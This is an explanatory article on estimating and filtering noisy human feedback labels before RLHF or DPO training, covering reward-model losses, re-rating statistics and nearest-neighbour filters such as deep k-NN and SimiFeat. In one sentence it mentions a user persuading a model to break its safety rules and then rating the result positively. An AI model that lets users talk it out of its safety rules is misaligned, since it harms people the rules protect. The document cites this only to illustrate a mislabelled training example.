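# Cleaning noisy human feedback labels with nearest-neighbour and data-valuation filters before training

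## Human ratings, the models trained on them, and the ways labels go wrong

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, which makes it fluent but not especially useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then show people the model's answers, record which ones they like, and train the model to produce similar ones. These recorded opinions are human feedback labels. Some are wrong, for example because a tired rater clicks the wrong button, rewards a confident tone, or has to pick between two equally bad answers.

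Label cleaning is the attempt to find and deal with such examples before training. One method, a neighbour filter, compares each label with the labels of similar examples. Another, data valuation, estimates how much each example helps or hurts a trained model.

### Ratings and choices

A rating gives a value to a single response, such as a thumbs up in a chat window or a score from 1 to 5. In a comparison, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. This produces a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes training on comparisons as the common practice, with ratings often kept as extra information. Many interfaces also have raters record how strongly they prefer the chosen response, but developers often discard that strength before training and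 keep only the choice.

Ratings can be turned into pairwise preferences by subtracting one score from the other, but the two forms do not always agree. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared the winners implied when annotators scored both responses in a pair together with those implied when each response was scored alone. The two methods were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons. Raters also use the same scale differently. Among the raters of visual quality in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Their pairwise choices agreed better. A 3 from one person and a 5 from another may therefore express the same opinion, and a filter that compares raw scores across raters will flag conflicts that do not exist.

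A very bad response can also be correctly labelled "chosen" because, as Lambert points out, it only has to be better than the alternative shown.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score r. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

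> P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap counts. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, shows that adding the same amount to every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so a raw score is no absolute measure of quality. The loss for one pair, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

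> loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The loss has the same form as a reward model's, but a response's score measures how much more probable the response is under the model being trained than under a frozen reference copy.

Suppose response A is better than B, a reward model already scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, and training can adjust the two scores directly with a step size of 1. The table shows one training step with a correct label and one with a flipped label.

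| | Correct label (A chosen) | Flipped label (B chosen) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability for the recorded choice | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Loss | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Change in A's score | +0.27 | −0.73 |
| Change in B's score | −0.27 | +0.73 |
| Scores after the step | A 1.77, B 0.23 | A 0.77, B 1.23 |

The flipped label reverses the update and makes it 2.7 times as large. The size of the update is one minus the probability in the first row, so a surprising label moves the model more than an expected one. If the gap had been 3 instead of 1, the flipped label's update would have been about 20 times as large as the correct label's. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about both reward models and DPO. The standard loss gives most weight to pairs whose labels disagree with the model's ranking, and mislabelled pairs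 are often among them. In a real network, the damage also spreads to the scores of other texts, because the model uses some of the same weights to compute them.

Random flips do less harm over a whole dataset than their effect on a single step suggests. If every careful judge prefers A but 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the best-fitting reward model gives A a 0.8 probability of being preferred, a reward gap of about 1.4. That probability is too low, but the model still ranks A first. The ranking stays correct as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped and the flips don't depend on what the responses contain.

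### What "wrong label" covers

A mislabelled example is one whose recorded label differs from the one a careful judge would give. This definition fits simple mistakes best. For *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) re-read part of Anthropic-HH, a public set of preference pairs about helpful and harmless answers. The label on one conversation is hard to defend. The user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked for other recommendations. The chosen response kept talking about board games, while the rejected one suggested dancing, a walk on the beach and cooking together.

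Models can tolerate a fair number of random errors in their training labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models scored 0.804 on one benchmark with a quarter of the training labels randomised, 0.757 with half, and 0.532, close to chance, with all of them.

Systematic bias is harder to tolerate. Hosking and Blunsom (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how assertive a model's answers sounded and found that this skewed how many factual errors people noticed. Lambert lists other biases, including preferences for length, flattery and strong openings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds drift, where labels change over time.

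As labels accumulate, a majority vote tends to cancel independent errors but not errors that lean the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) use this argument in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* to suggest that raters under sustained stress might shift their judgements together. They propose a way to check this but have not measured the effect. Shared bias from any source is also a problem for neighbour filters, because a biased label doesn't conflict with neighbours that are equally biased.

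Shifting the ratings systematically, as a miscalibrated scale would, hardly hurt the models in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. Biases are dangerous when they are tied to some feature of the response, because a model can learn to produce that feature.

Other troublesome examples have no correct label to recover, in some cases because they are ambiguous. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper, reported that even its own authors found it hard to label summaries consistently, because each candidate tended to have a different defect and they had to weigh one against another.

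In other cases, the material gives raters little basis for a preference. One Anthropic-HH user asked whether to rob a neighbour's house late at night, and both responses helped with the planning. The original raters had no "both are bad" option, so they had to choose one. Raters may also have no opinion about a trivial prompt. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) borrows the term "non-attitude" from survey research for an answer that people give without holding any opinion, and uses the rating of a routine greeting as an example. A rater with no opinion may well answer differently if asked again.

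Raters also disagree because their tastes differ. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied disagreements between raters in the datasets MultiPref, where people compare responses, and HelpSteer2, where they score each response from 1 to 5. In one example, the prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and raters split between a 356-word response and a 53-word one. Factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt played a part in more than 75% of the disagreements. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the cases sampled from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2. A majority vote hides these disagreements because a three-to-two split produces the same label as a unanimous verdict.

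A label is wrong if the rater slipped or if a bias changed the answer. A biased label can still be right, since a long response can win because of its length and also be the better one. Labels on ambiguous examples, on pairs that raters can't judge and on matters of taste are not wrong in this sense, and flipping one replaces one arbitrary answer with another. A developer may still want to remove some of them because they teach the model little or teach it false certainty. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses a similar division during training. It sorts pairs into clean, flipped and tied, then reinforces the clean pairs, reverses the flipped ones and discourages the model from learning a strong preference from the ties.

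Whether a label is wrong depends on the standard used to judge it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives an example of a real user who gave positive feedback after persuading a model to break its safety rules. The label accurately records what that user wanted, but it is wrong for training a model meant to be harmless. The word "helpful" causes a similar but less obvious problem. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each rater can apply their own reading consistently, in which case the fault lies with the instructions.

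*VariErr NLI* (2024) reports that little was known about what separates an error from plausible variation, even in the narrow task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and introduces a dataset to study the question. Real errors and honest disagreements also occur on the same kinds of examples, so any set of suspicious labels will probably contain both. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes preference noise as dependent on the example, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

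### Similarity, and how to grade a filter

A neighbour filter needs a way to measure how similar two texts are. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that similar texts get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose one explanation of how to reset a router is at (0.9, 0.2), another is at (0.8, 0.3) and a poem is at (0.1, 0.9). The two explanations are 0.14 apart, and the first is 1.06 from the poem. The k nearest neighbours of an example are the k other examples closest to it. If a router explanation has a thumbs down but its five nearest neighbours all have a thumbs up, its label is worth checking.

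Now take ten rated replies from a large dataset, and suppose that a careful judge has found three of the labels to be wrong. For each reply, the filter computes a suspicion score, the share of its five nearest neighbours that carry the opposite label:

- wrong labels: 1.0, 0.8, 0.2
- correct labels: 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0, 0

If the filter flags every reply with a score above one half, it flags four replies, two of which are mislabelled. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are mislabelled, here 2 out of 4, or 50%. Recall is the share of mislabelled replies that the filter flags, here 2 out of 3, or 67%. Lowering the threshold enough to flag the third mislabelled reply would also flag two more correctly labelled ones.

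AUROC measures the quality of the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly picked mislabelled example gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly picked clean one. This example has 21 possible pairs of a wrong label and a correct one, and the wrong label scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A filter can have a respectable AUROC but poor precision when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a filter catches 45 of them but also flags a tenth of the correct labels. It flags 140 labels in total, and about two thirds of those are correct.

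### Cleaning the data or changing the loss

A developer who distrusts the labels can also change the training loss to tolerate noise instead of cleaning the data. Robust DPO, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it, assumes that every label had the same chance of being flipped and subtracts the expected effect of the flips. This kind of loss keeps every example but doesn't produce a list of suspect labels for people to review.

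Cleaning happens before training and can be combined with methods that handle noise during training. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) split cleaning into two decisions: which data are unreliable, and whether to remove or correct them. They count poor prompts and poor responses as unreliable data, as well as bad labels. People can inspect the cleaned dataset and use it with either a reward model or DPO. But the filter's mistakes carry over into the dataset, and the model can't learn from good examples deleted by accident.

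The work of cleaning runs in this order:

1. Estimate the noise rate, the share of labels that are wrong, with the help of a trusted set, a small sample whose labels someone has checked carefully.
2. Flag the examples whose labels conflict with those of their nearest neighbours.
3. Score each example by its contribution to a model's performance. The usual measure is the Shapley value, the example's average contribution when the examples are added in every possible order.
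4. Treat the suspects by removing them, flipping them, asking for a new rating or leaving them alone.
5. Test whether training on the cleaned data gives a more reliable model than training on the original data. One measure is reward accuracy, how often the trained model scores the chosen response above the rejected one, and the pairs used for this test need trustworthy labels of their own.

The estimate of the label error rate comes first because it limits how many wrong labels the filters can plausibly find. If 5% of the labels are wrong and a filter flags 30% of the dataset, at least five out of six flags are false alarms.

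## Estimating how many labels are wrong and building a trusted set

The most direct way to measure label noise is to have careful people rate part of the dataset again. A developer draws 200 examples at random, hides the original labels from the raters, and counts how many of those labels the new judgements show to be wrong. If 36 are wrong, the estimated noise rate is 18%. The 200 checked examples also become the start of a trusted set.

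### Re-rating a random sample

A sample of 200 gives only a rough answer. The usual 95% interval for a share p found in n examples is

> p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The estimated share of wrong labels here is 18%, and the true share probably lies between about 13% and 23%. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many examples.

The formula fails when errors are rare. If a sample of 50 labels contains no errors, the formula gives an interval of zero width, whereas the Clopper-Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities, shows that up to 7% of the labels in the full dataset could be wrong. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* on four datasets that record whether a text is consistent with its source. In BEGIN, a dialogue dataset, they judged 21.2% of 160 sampled labels to be wrong and put the lower bound for the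 whole dataset at 15.8%.

The re-raters make mistakes too, and each one looks like an error in the dataset. If 10% of the original labels are wrong and the re-rater independently slips on 5% of examples, the two will disagree on 14%. At least two people should therefore rate the sample separately. Cohen's kappa then measures how much they agree beyond what chance would produce:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

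Suppose two re-raters agree on 82% of the sample. If they are choosing between two responses shown in random order, each will pick the first one about half the time, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. If they are instead giving thumbs up or down, and each gives a thumbs up 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Kappa is then zero, because two people rating at random in those proportions would agree just as often.

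Kappa measures consistency between raters, so two raters who share a bias can score very well. A low value is more informative because it means that at least one rater is unreliable or the examples have no clear answer.

Nahum and colleagues provide a useful model for the procedure. Two of the authors, who knew the guidelines, independently rated shuffled examples without seeing the original labels or any model's prediction, then discussed the cases on which they differed. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, rose from 0.486 before the discussion to 0.851 after it. The first number is the better guide to how hard the task is, because the ratings were no longer independent after the discussion. The examples were also harder than average, because the experts rated only cases where language models' predictions differed from the original label.

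Cheap re-rating can be worse than none. In the same study, crowd workers with minimal qualifications reached a kappa of only 0.07, even though the researchers reviewed every annotation and sent rejected ones back to be redone. Trained crowd workers may well do better, since the researchers deliberately studied the lower end of the range.

People who re-rate human feedback labels should know the instructions the original raters received, should not have produced the labels themselves, and should answer the same kind of question. *Peering Through Preferences* found more ties when people scored responses than when they compared them, so if new scores were used to check comparisons, some disagreements would come from the change of format and not from labelling errors. Experts are a good reference for factual mistakes and misread instructions but a weaker one for taste, although a study of Alexa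 users' ratings, described later, did rely on expert comparisons.

### What to do with "cannot tell"

Re-raters need to be able to decline to pick a winner. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) added "both are good" and "both are bad" to the usual two choices in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, the study behind the board-game example. Three members of their lab re-rated 160 pairs from Anthropic-HH and explained each decision in writing. By majority vote, they called both responses bad in a quarter of the pairs, where the original raters had been forced to choose one.

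Developers should count "impossible to judge" answers separately from errors. Suppose that, of the 200 re-rated examples, 36 labels are wrong and 24 more are impossible to judge. The noise rate is 18% of the whole sample, or about 20% of the 176 examples that have an answer. Developers can report either figure if they say which one it is. Huang, Zong and colleagues point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that DPO normally treats divided and unanimous pairs alike, so the 24 undecidable examples should stay marked during training too.

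Someone may also answer "cannot tell" because they lack the knowledge to judge, which is common with code or medicine. A specialist should give a second opinion before the example is marked undecidable.

### Why part of the trusted set must stay unused

Developers can use the trusted set to tune the filter, for example by finding the threshold that catches the most errors without too many false alarms, and later to test whether the trained model has improved. These two uses need separate examples. A developer who tries twenty thresholds on 200 examples and keeps the best one has partly fitted the filter to chance features of those examples, so its score on them will be too high. Part of the trusted set should therefore be reserved for the final test and not used for any earlier decision. Different responses to the same prompt, or to near-copies of it, should go on the same side of the split.

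The held-back labels have to be clean because errors in a test set can change which model ranks first. Nahum and colleagues ranked nine models on the original labels and again on the corrected ones. DeBERTa-v3, a small model they had trained for the task, fell from second place to eighth, while GPT-4 rose from third to first.

Cleaning the test labels automatically doesn't solve this problem. Yeh and colleagues report that a DPO model trained on the original Anthropic-HH data predicted 72% of the preferences in its test set, while one trained on their cleaned version predicted 83% in its own test set. If the reward models that cleaned the training data also cleaned the second test set, some of the gain may come only from using the same cleaning method on both. A few hundred labels checked by people who never saw the filter's output would show whether it does.

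### Estimating noise from neighbours

Re-rating is slow, and a developer may want separate noise rates for many topics or kinds of label. Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to estimate noise without clean labels. Their estimator, HOC (high-order consensus), uses how often neighbouring examples carry the same label.

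In the simplest case, the labels are thumbs up or down, neighbours always share the same true label, and each recorded label has flipped independently with probability e. Two neighbouring labels agree if neither flipped or if both did:

> agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If 68% of neighbouring labels agree, the flip rate e could be either 0.2 or 0.8, because both give 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. No amount of counting can distinguish a dataset with 20% of its labels flipped from one with 80% flipped. Zhu and colleagues rule out 0.8 by assuming that examples of each true class are more likely to get the correct label than any particular wrong one. With two classes and equal flip rates, this means that e is below one half.

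The estimate becomes less reliable as noise increases. Agreement is 82% at a noise rate of 10%, 58% at 30% and 52% at 40%, so in very noisy datasets a small error in measured agreement changes the estimated noise rate a lot.

Real raters may also flip one label more often than the other. A polite user might give a thumbs up to a bad reply but rarely a thumbs down to a good one. We then have to estimate three unknowns, which are the share of replies that are truly good, the flip rate for good replies and the flip rate for bad ones. Single labels and pairs of neighbours give only two independent numbers, so different combinations of the three unknowns can fit the data equally well. The table compares two imaginary datasets.

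| | Equal flip rates | Polite users |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are truly good | 50% | 31% |
| Good replies recorded as thumbs down | 20% | 5% |
| Bad replies recorded as thumbs up | 20% | 30% |
| Labels that are thumbs up | 50% | 50% |
| Two neighbours both thumbs up | 34% | 34% |
| Three neighbours all thumbs up | 26% | 28% |

Only the last row separates them. If p is the share of truly good replies, e₁ the flip rate for good replies and e₂ the flip rate for bad ones, the frequency in that row is

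> P(three thumbs up) = p(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − p)e₂³

Zhu and colleagues proved that how often three neighbours' labels agree is enough to determine all the flip rates, even with more than two classes, as long as their assumptions hold and the frequencies of agreement are known exactly. In practice these frequencies are estimated by counting, and telling 26% from 28% takes well over a thousand separate groups of three.

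The program finds the two nearest neighbours of each sampled example, counts how often each combination of labels occurs, and searches for the class shares and flip rates that best reproduce those counts. It doesn't classify individual labels as right or wrong, so it doesn't matter that two mislabelled neighbours would sometimes outvote a correct label.

A filter needs to know how likely each label is to be wrong. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2022) uses Bayes' rule to calculate this from the flip rates, for example by converting the share of bad replies that get a thumbs up into the share of thumbs up that are wrong. In the dataset with polite users, about 42% of the thumbs up are wrong but only 3% of the thumbs down. The overall noise rate of 22% doesn't show this difference, and a filter that removed equal shares of both labels would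 do a lot of damage.

### When the neighbour estimate goes wrong

The estimate depends on neighbours having the same true label. Zhu, Song and Liu checked this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images. An example and its two nearest neighbours belonged to the same class at least 99.8% of the time when the embeddings came from a network trained on clean labels. When 40% of the training labels were wrong, the share fell to about 80% on CIFAR-10 and 65–68% on CIFAR-100.

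When neighbours have different true labels, the estimator counts the difference as noise. Suppose the real noise rate is 10%, but 15% of neighbouring examples differ in their true label. Agreement drops from 82% to 72%, and the simple formula returns a noise rate of about 17%. But the shared biases that a neighbour filter misses make the estimate too low.

Text is harder than pictures of everyday objects because two replies about the same medicine can be close together in embedding space even when one gives the right dose and the other a dangerous one. *Beyond Images* (2022) addresses this weakness with an estimator for tasks with lower-quality features.

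Preference pairs raise a further difficulty because, if the order of the responses is random, two pairs on the same topic have no reason to share a label such as "the first response is better". The embedding has to capture how the two responses differ, for instance by subtracting one response's embedding from the other's. Even then, the same difference may improve the answer to one prompt and worsen the answer to another.

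It is best to check the neighbour estimate against a re-rated sample. If HOC gives 25% and careful re-rating gives 12% plus or minus 4, the embeddings are the more likely source of the discrepancy. Once the two roughly agree, the neighbour estimate can be used for topics where the re-rated sample is too small.

### Published estimates for preference data

Several studies have used reward models to estimate noise in preference datasets. Yeh and colleagues scored Anthropic-HH with eight publicly available reward models that did well on RewardBench, a benchmark for such models. For each pair, they counted how many of the eight gave a higher score to the response that the human rater had chosen.

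All eight models contradicted the human label in 7% of the pairs, and between five and seven did so in another 19%. The paper adds these together and describes more than 25% of the dataset as having low or no agreement. The estimated noise rate depends heavily on the cutoff. It is 7% if a label counts as wrong only when all eight models contradict it, 26% if a majority is enough, and 63% if one model is enough.

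The three lab members who re-rated 160 pairs preferred the rejected response in a quarter of them, with a kappa of 0.46. This 25% can't be taken as the noise rate for Anthropic-HH because the researchers drew 40 pairs from each of four groups, defined by how many of eight reward models agreed with the label. Pairs that all eight models contradicted therefore made up a quarter of the sample but only 7% of the dataset. If three quarters of the labels in that group were wrong, they would add 19 points to the sample's error rate and 5 points to the dataset's.

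The study's more lasting contribution is its list of six reasons why labels were unreliable. The researchers examined three kinds of suspicious pair: those where all eight models and most of the re-raters opposed the label, those where both responses were bad, and those where the re-raters disagreed. The table shows what share of each kind they attributed to each reason.

| Source of unreliability | Example | Models and re-raters oppose label | Both responses bad | Re-raters disagree |
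|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mistake | Asked for dog presents, the chosen response says to ask the dog | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Subjective request | One response suggests shopping, the other a zoo | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | A direct answer against a follow-up question | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | Weak tips for cooling down, which one rater finds acceptable | 6% | 0% | 37% |
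| Both harmful | Both help the user to cheat in exams | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both wrong or irrelevant | Both wander off to TV shows | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Even when eight models and most of the re-raters disagreed with a label, it was a plain mistake in only 64% of cases. When the re-raters disagreed with one another, almost none of the labels were plain mistakes. A majority of the models disagreed with 39% of the labels in the harmlessness half of the dataset, but only 21% in the helpfulness half. The re-raters often found both responses bad in the harmlessness half, but the models had no "both are bad" option.

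In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five open DPO datasets. They scored both responses in every pair with one reward model, FsfairX, and checked whether the chosen response scored higher. In four of the datasets (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2), 20–30% of the pairs failed this check.

These figures measure how often the judge disagrees with the labels, which is not the same as the rate of human error. UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4 scores, so a conflict there is between two models. The judge, FsfairX, was also trained partly on UltraFeedback, which overlaps heavily with TuluDPO, so it is less independent of both datasets. Some of the conflicts are probably ties. UltraFeedback sometimes gives both responses the same score, which makes the choice between them arbitrary, and most HelpSteer2 pairs had nearly equal rewards.

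The fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, had fewer conflicts. Its rejected responses are programs with bugs inserted on purpose, so its labels should be correct, and the remaining conflicts are more likely to be the reward model's mistakes. Djuhera and colleagues also tried a second reward model on two of the datasets and found similar distributions of score differences. This gives some support to the overall rate, but two models can produce similar distributions even if they conflict with the labels on different pairs.

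A neighbour-based audit of safety datasets, covered in the next section, estimated their label error rate at 6.16%. One method in Yeh and Li's benchmark trains reward models on the dataset itself and treats the pairs with the smallest score gaps as mislabelled. The user chooses in advance what share of pairs to flag, between 10% and 40% in the benchmark experiments, so that share is not an estimate of how noisy the data are.

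### From a model's objections to a noise rate

A reward model can disagree with a person because the person made a mistake, because the model is wrong, or because neither response is clearly better. Nahum and colleagues measured how often the person was wrong by comparing the original labels with the predictions of a group of language models and having experts settle the conflicts. The labels in that study were factual judgements, which usually have a right answer, so preference data may well contain more errors.

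| Dataset | Labels the models contradicted | Labels judged wrong after expert review |
|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

Counting every label the models disagreed with as wrong would have overstated the noise in every dataset, by a factor of 1.6 in BEGIN and 3.6 in PAWS. PAWS also had more disagreements than VitaminC but fewer errors. Disagreements were most reliable as a sign of error when the models were confident. Above 95% confidence, more than two thirds of the labels they disagreed with were wrong.

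A developer can correct for this by checking a random sample from both sides. Suppose a reward model contradicts 25% of the labels in a dataset. People re-rate 100 of the contradicted labels and find 45 wrong, then re-rate 100 of the others and find 5 wrong. The estimated noise rate is

> 0.25 × 0.45 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.15

or 15%, well below the model's 25%. The second sample can seem like a waste of effort, because nearly all of those labels are fine. Nahum and colleagues skipped it and accepted every original label that the models agreed with, so their error rates leave out any mistake that the raters and the models shared. In this example, skipping it would have missed a quarter of the errors and given an estimate of 11%.

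## Flagging labels that conflict with their neighbours

Neighbour filters are meant to identify which labels are wrong, whereas a noise rate gives only how many. The filters differ mainly in how they measure similarity and how they count the neighbours' votes.

### From Wilson's rule to deep k-NN

Wilson published an early filter of this kind in 1972, known today as edited nearest neighbours. It works in three steps:

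1. Find the three nearest neighbours of each training example.
2. Mark the example if its label differs from the majority label of those three.
3. Delete the marked examples after checking the whole dataset.

The rule needs a sensible distance measure, but no noise estimate or trained model. Ordinary distance works well enough for a table of measurements, such as petal length and width, but badly for raw images, since two photos of the same cat can differ in nearly every pixel.

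Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020), in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, keep the vote but use a neural network to measure distance. They first train a preliminary network on the noisy labels, then find each example's neighbours by comparing the network's logits, the raw scores for each possible label before conversion into probabilities. They drop the examples whose labels lose the vote and train a new network on the rest. The preliminary network has learned to ignore differences that don't affect the label, such as the background of a photo, so distances between logits are more meaningful than distances between pixels.

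If a trusted set is available, the method also uses it to choose the preliminary network's training data. It trains one network on 70% of the trusted set and another on the same examples plus the noisy data, then checks which does better on the remaining 30%.

Bahri and colleagues flipped labels at random in 11 datasets of images and measurements, with trusted sets of three sizes, and averaged the final model's error over noise rates from 0 to 100%. Filtering matched or beat the other training methods in 27 of the 33 cases. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, it did slightly worse than training on everything. It also did worse on the larger image datasets when each class was confused with one particular other class, a pattern where wrong labels can agree with one another and win the vote among neighbours.

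The paper also proves that, with enough data, the vote disagrees with a label only when that label is not the most probable one for such an example. The proof assumes that the wrong labels are well spread out, and it covers only examples where one label is clearly more probable than the other. The number of neighbours required grows quickly as opinions get closer to an even split, so a 60/40 split needs four times as many as a 70/30 split.

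This guarantee is less useful for human feedback than for photos. Suppose that, for a certain kind of question, 70% of careful raters prefer a short answer and 30% prefer a long one. "Short" is then the most probable label, so a filter that satisfies the theorem exactly will flag the honest choices of the other 30%.

### SimiFeat: a vote and a ranking

Deep k-NN measures distance using a network trained on the noisy labels. SimiFeat, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses embeddings from a model that was not trained on them. Like the HOC estimator, it assumes that neighbours usually share a true label and that raters mislabel them at the same rates, so their labels can be treated as repeated noisy measurements of one true label.

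The filter first computes a soft label, the share of neighbours that carry each possible label. If seven of ten neighbours have a thumbs up, the soft label is (0.7, 0.3). The voting version flags an example when its recorded label differs from the most common label among its neighbours. Zhu and colleagues used ten neighbours throughout. They also ran the filter 21 times on randomly altered copies of each image and flagged a label only if most runs did.

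A vote treats a 6–4 majority and a 10–0 majority alike. The ranking version keeps this information by giving each example a score, the cosine similarity between its soft label and its recorded label. This amounts to dividing the share of neighbours that agree with the recorded label by the length of the whole soft label:

> score = share for the recorded label / √(sum of the squared shares for all labels)

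A low score suggests that a label may be wrong. Zhu and colleagues use three examples to show why the division helps. Each example has three possible labels, and the true label is always 1.

| Example | Neighbours with labels 1, 2 and 3 | Recorded label | Share agreeing | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 1 (correct) | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 2 (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.55 |
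| C | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 (correct) | 0.34 | 0.59 |

Sorting by the share of agreeing neighbours would rank C as the most suspicious, even though its label is correct and has more support than any other. The cosine score ranks B as the most suspicious instead, because it also takes the shares of the rival labels into account. C's share of 0.34 against two rivals at 0.33 is better support than B's 0.40 against one rival at 0.60.

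With only two possible labels, as in thumbs or preference pairs, the second share is one minus the first, so the cosine score puts the examples in the same order as the method it refines. It can change the order for ratings from 1 to 5, but it treats a 4 and a 1 as equally different from a 5. Averaging the neighbours' ratings, as the study of Alexa users did, avoids that problem.

SimiFeat sorts the examples separately for each recorded label and flags those with the lowest scores. The number to flag comes from the estimated flip rates:

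> number flagged with label j = number of examples with label j × estimated chance that label j is wrong

For the polite users described earlier, with 500 of each label, the filter would flag 210 thumbs up (42%) and 15 thumbs down (3%).

If this estimate is exactly right, the filter flags as many labels as are wrong, so false alarms and missed errors are equal in number and precision equals recall. If the estimate is too high, the filter also flags labels that most of their neighbours support, to fill its quota. The voting version has no quota, so it doesn't need the estimate.

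### How often the vote is right

Suppose 20% of 1,000 thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels are flipped at random, and a filter flags each label that disagrees with the majority of its nine nearest neighbours. If all nine share the example's true label, the majority is wrong only when at least five of their labels were flipped, which happens about 2% of the time. The filter then flags 196 of the 200 wrong labels and 16 of the 800 correct ones, for a precision of about 92%.

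Now suppose that each neighbour shares the true label only 70% of the time. A neighbour's recorded label matches the example's true label if the two examples share a true label and the neighbour's label wasn't flipped, or if they differ and a flip happened to hide the difference:

> 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

With nine such votes, the majority is wrong about 23% of the time. The table shows what this does to the filter.

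| | All neighbours share the true label | Each shares it 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Vote is wrong | 2% | 23% |
| Wrong labels flagged, of 200 | 196 | 155 |
| Correct labels flagged, of 800 | 16 | 181 |
| Precision | 92% | 46% |
| Recall | 98% | 77% |

Both columns have the same noise rate and number of neighbours and differ only in the embedding. With the worse embedding, more than half of the flags are false alarms. Precision falls much further than recall because there are four times as many correct labels as wrong ones.

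With Wilson's three neighbours and a perfect embedding, the vote would be wrong 10% of the time, and precision would be 68%. More votes would help if the extra neighbours were as likely to share the true label as the first three, but each additional neighbour is farther away and less likely to share it. The next table assumes that the share of neighbours with the same true label falls from 95% among the nearest three to 60% among the nearest 101.

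| Number of neighbours (k) | Average share with the same true label | Vote is wrong | Vote is wrong if all shared it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 13% | 10% |
| 9 | 90% | 6% | 2% |
| 25 | 80% | 3% | 0.04% |
| 101 | 60% | 11% | practically never |

The best k in this invented dataset is somewhere around 25. With an embedding that got worse faster, it would be smaller.

Zhu and colleagues describe the same trade-off with a lower bound on how often the vote is right:

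> P(vote is right) ≥ P(all k neighbours share the true label) × P(most of the k + 1 labels are right)

The bound multiplies the chance that all k neighbours share the example's true label by the chance that most of the k + 1 labels, including the example's own, are correct. As k grows, the first chance falls and the second rises. At a noise rate of 40%, going from 5 neighbours to 20 raises the second from 0.54 to about 0.83. If all 5 neighbours share the true label 80% of the time, all 20 would have to share it at least 53% of the time for the larger k to improve the bound.

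Bahri and colleagues used 50 neighbours for small datasets and 500 for the rest, and found that the exact number made little difference. This need not conflict with SimiFeat's choice of ten, because the two filters measure distance differently. A network trained on the labels pulls each class into a large cluster, so the 500th neighbour of a cat is probably still a cat. A general text embedding doesn't group replies into good and bad, and the 500th neighbour of a reply about routers may be about a different topic, such as printers.

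The trusted set can be used to choose k. For each example in the part reserved for tuning, the k nearest neighbours vote on a label, with k set to 5, 10, 25 and 50 in turn. The best k is the one whose votes most often match the careful labels. This also compares embeddings fairly, since a poor one will do badly at every k.

### Why embeddings should not come from the noisy labels

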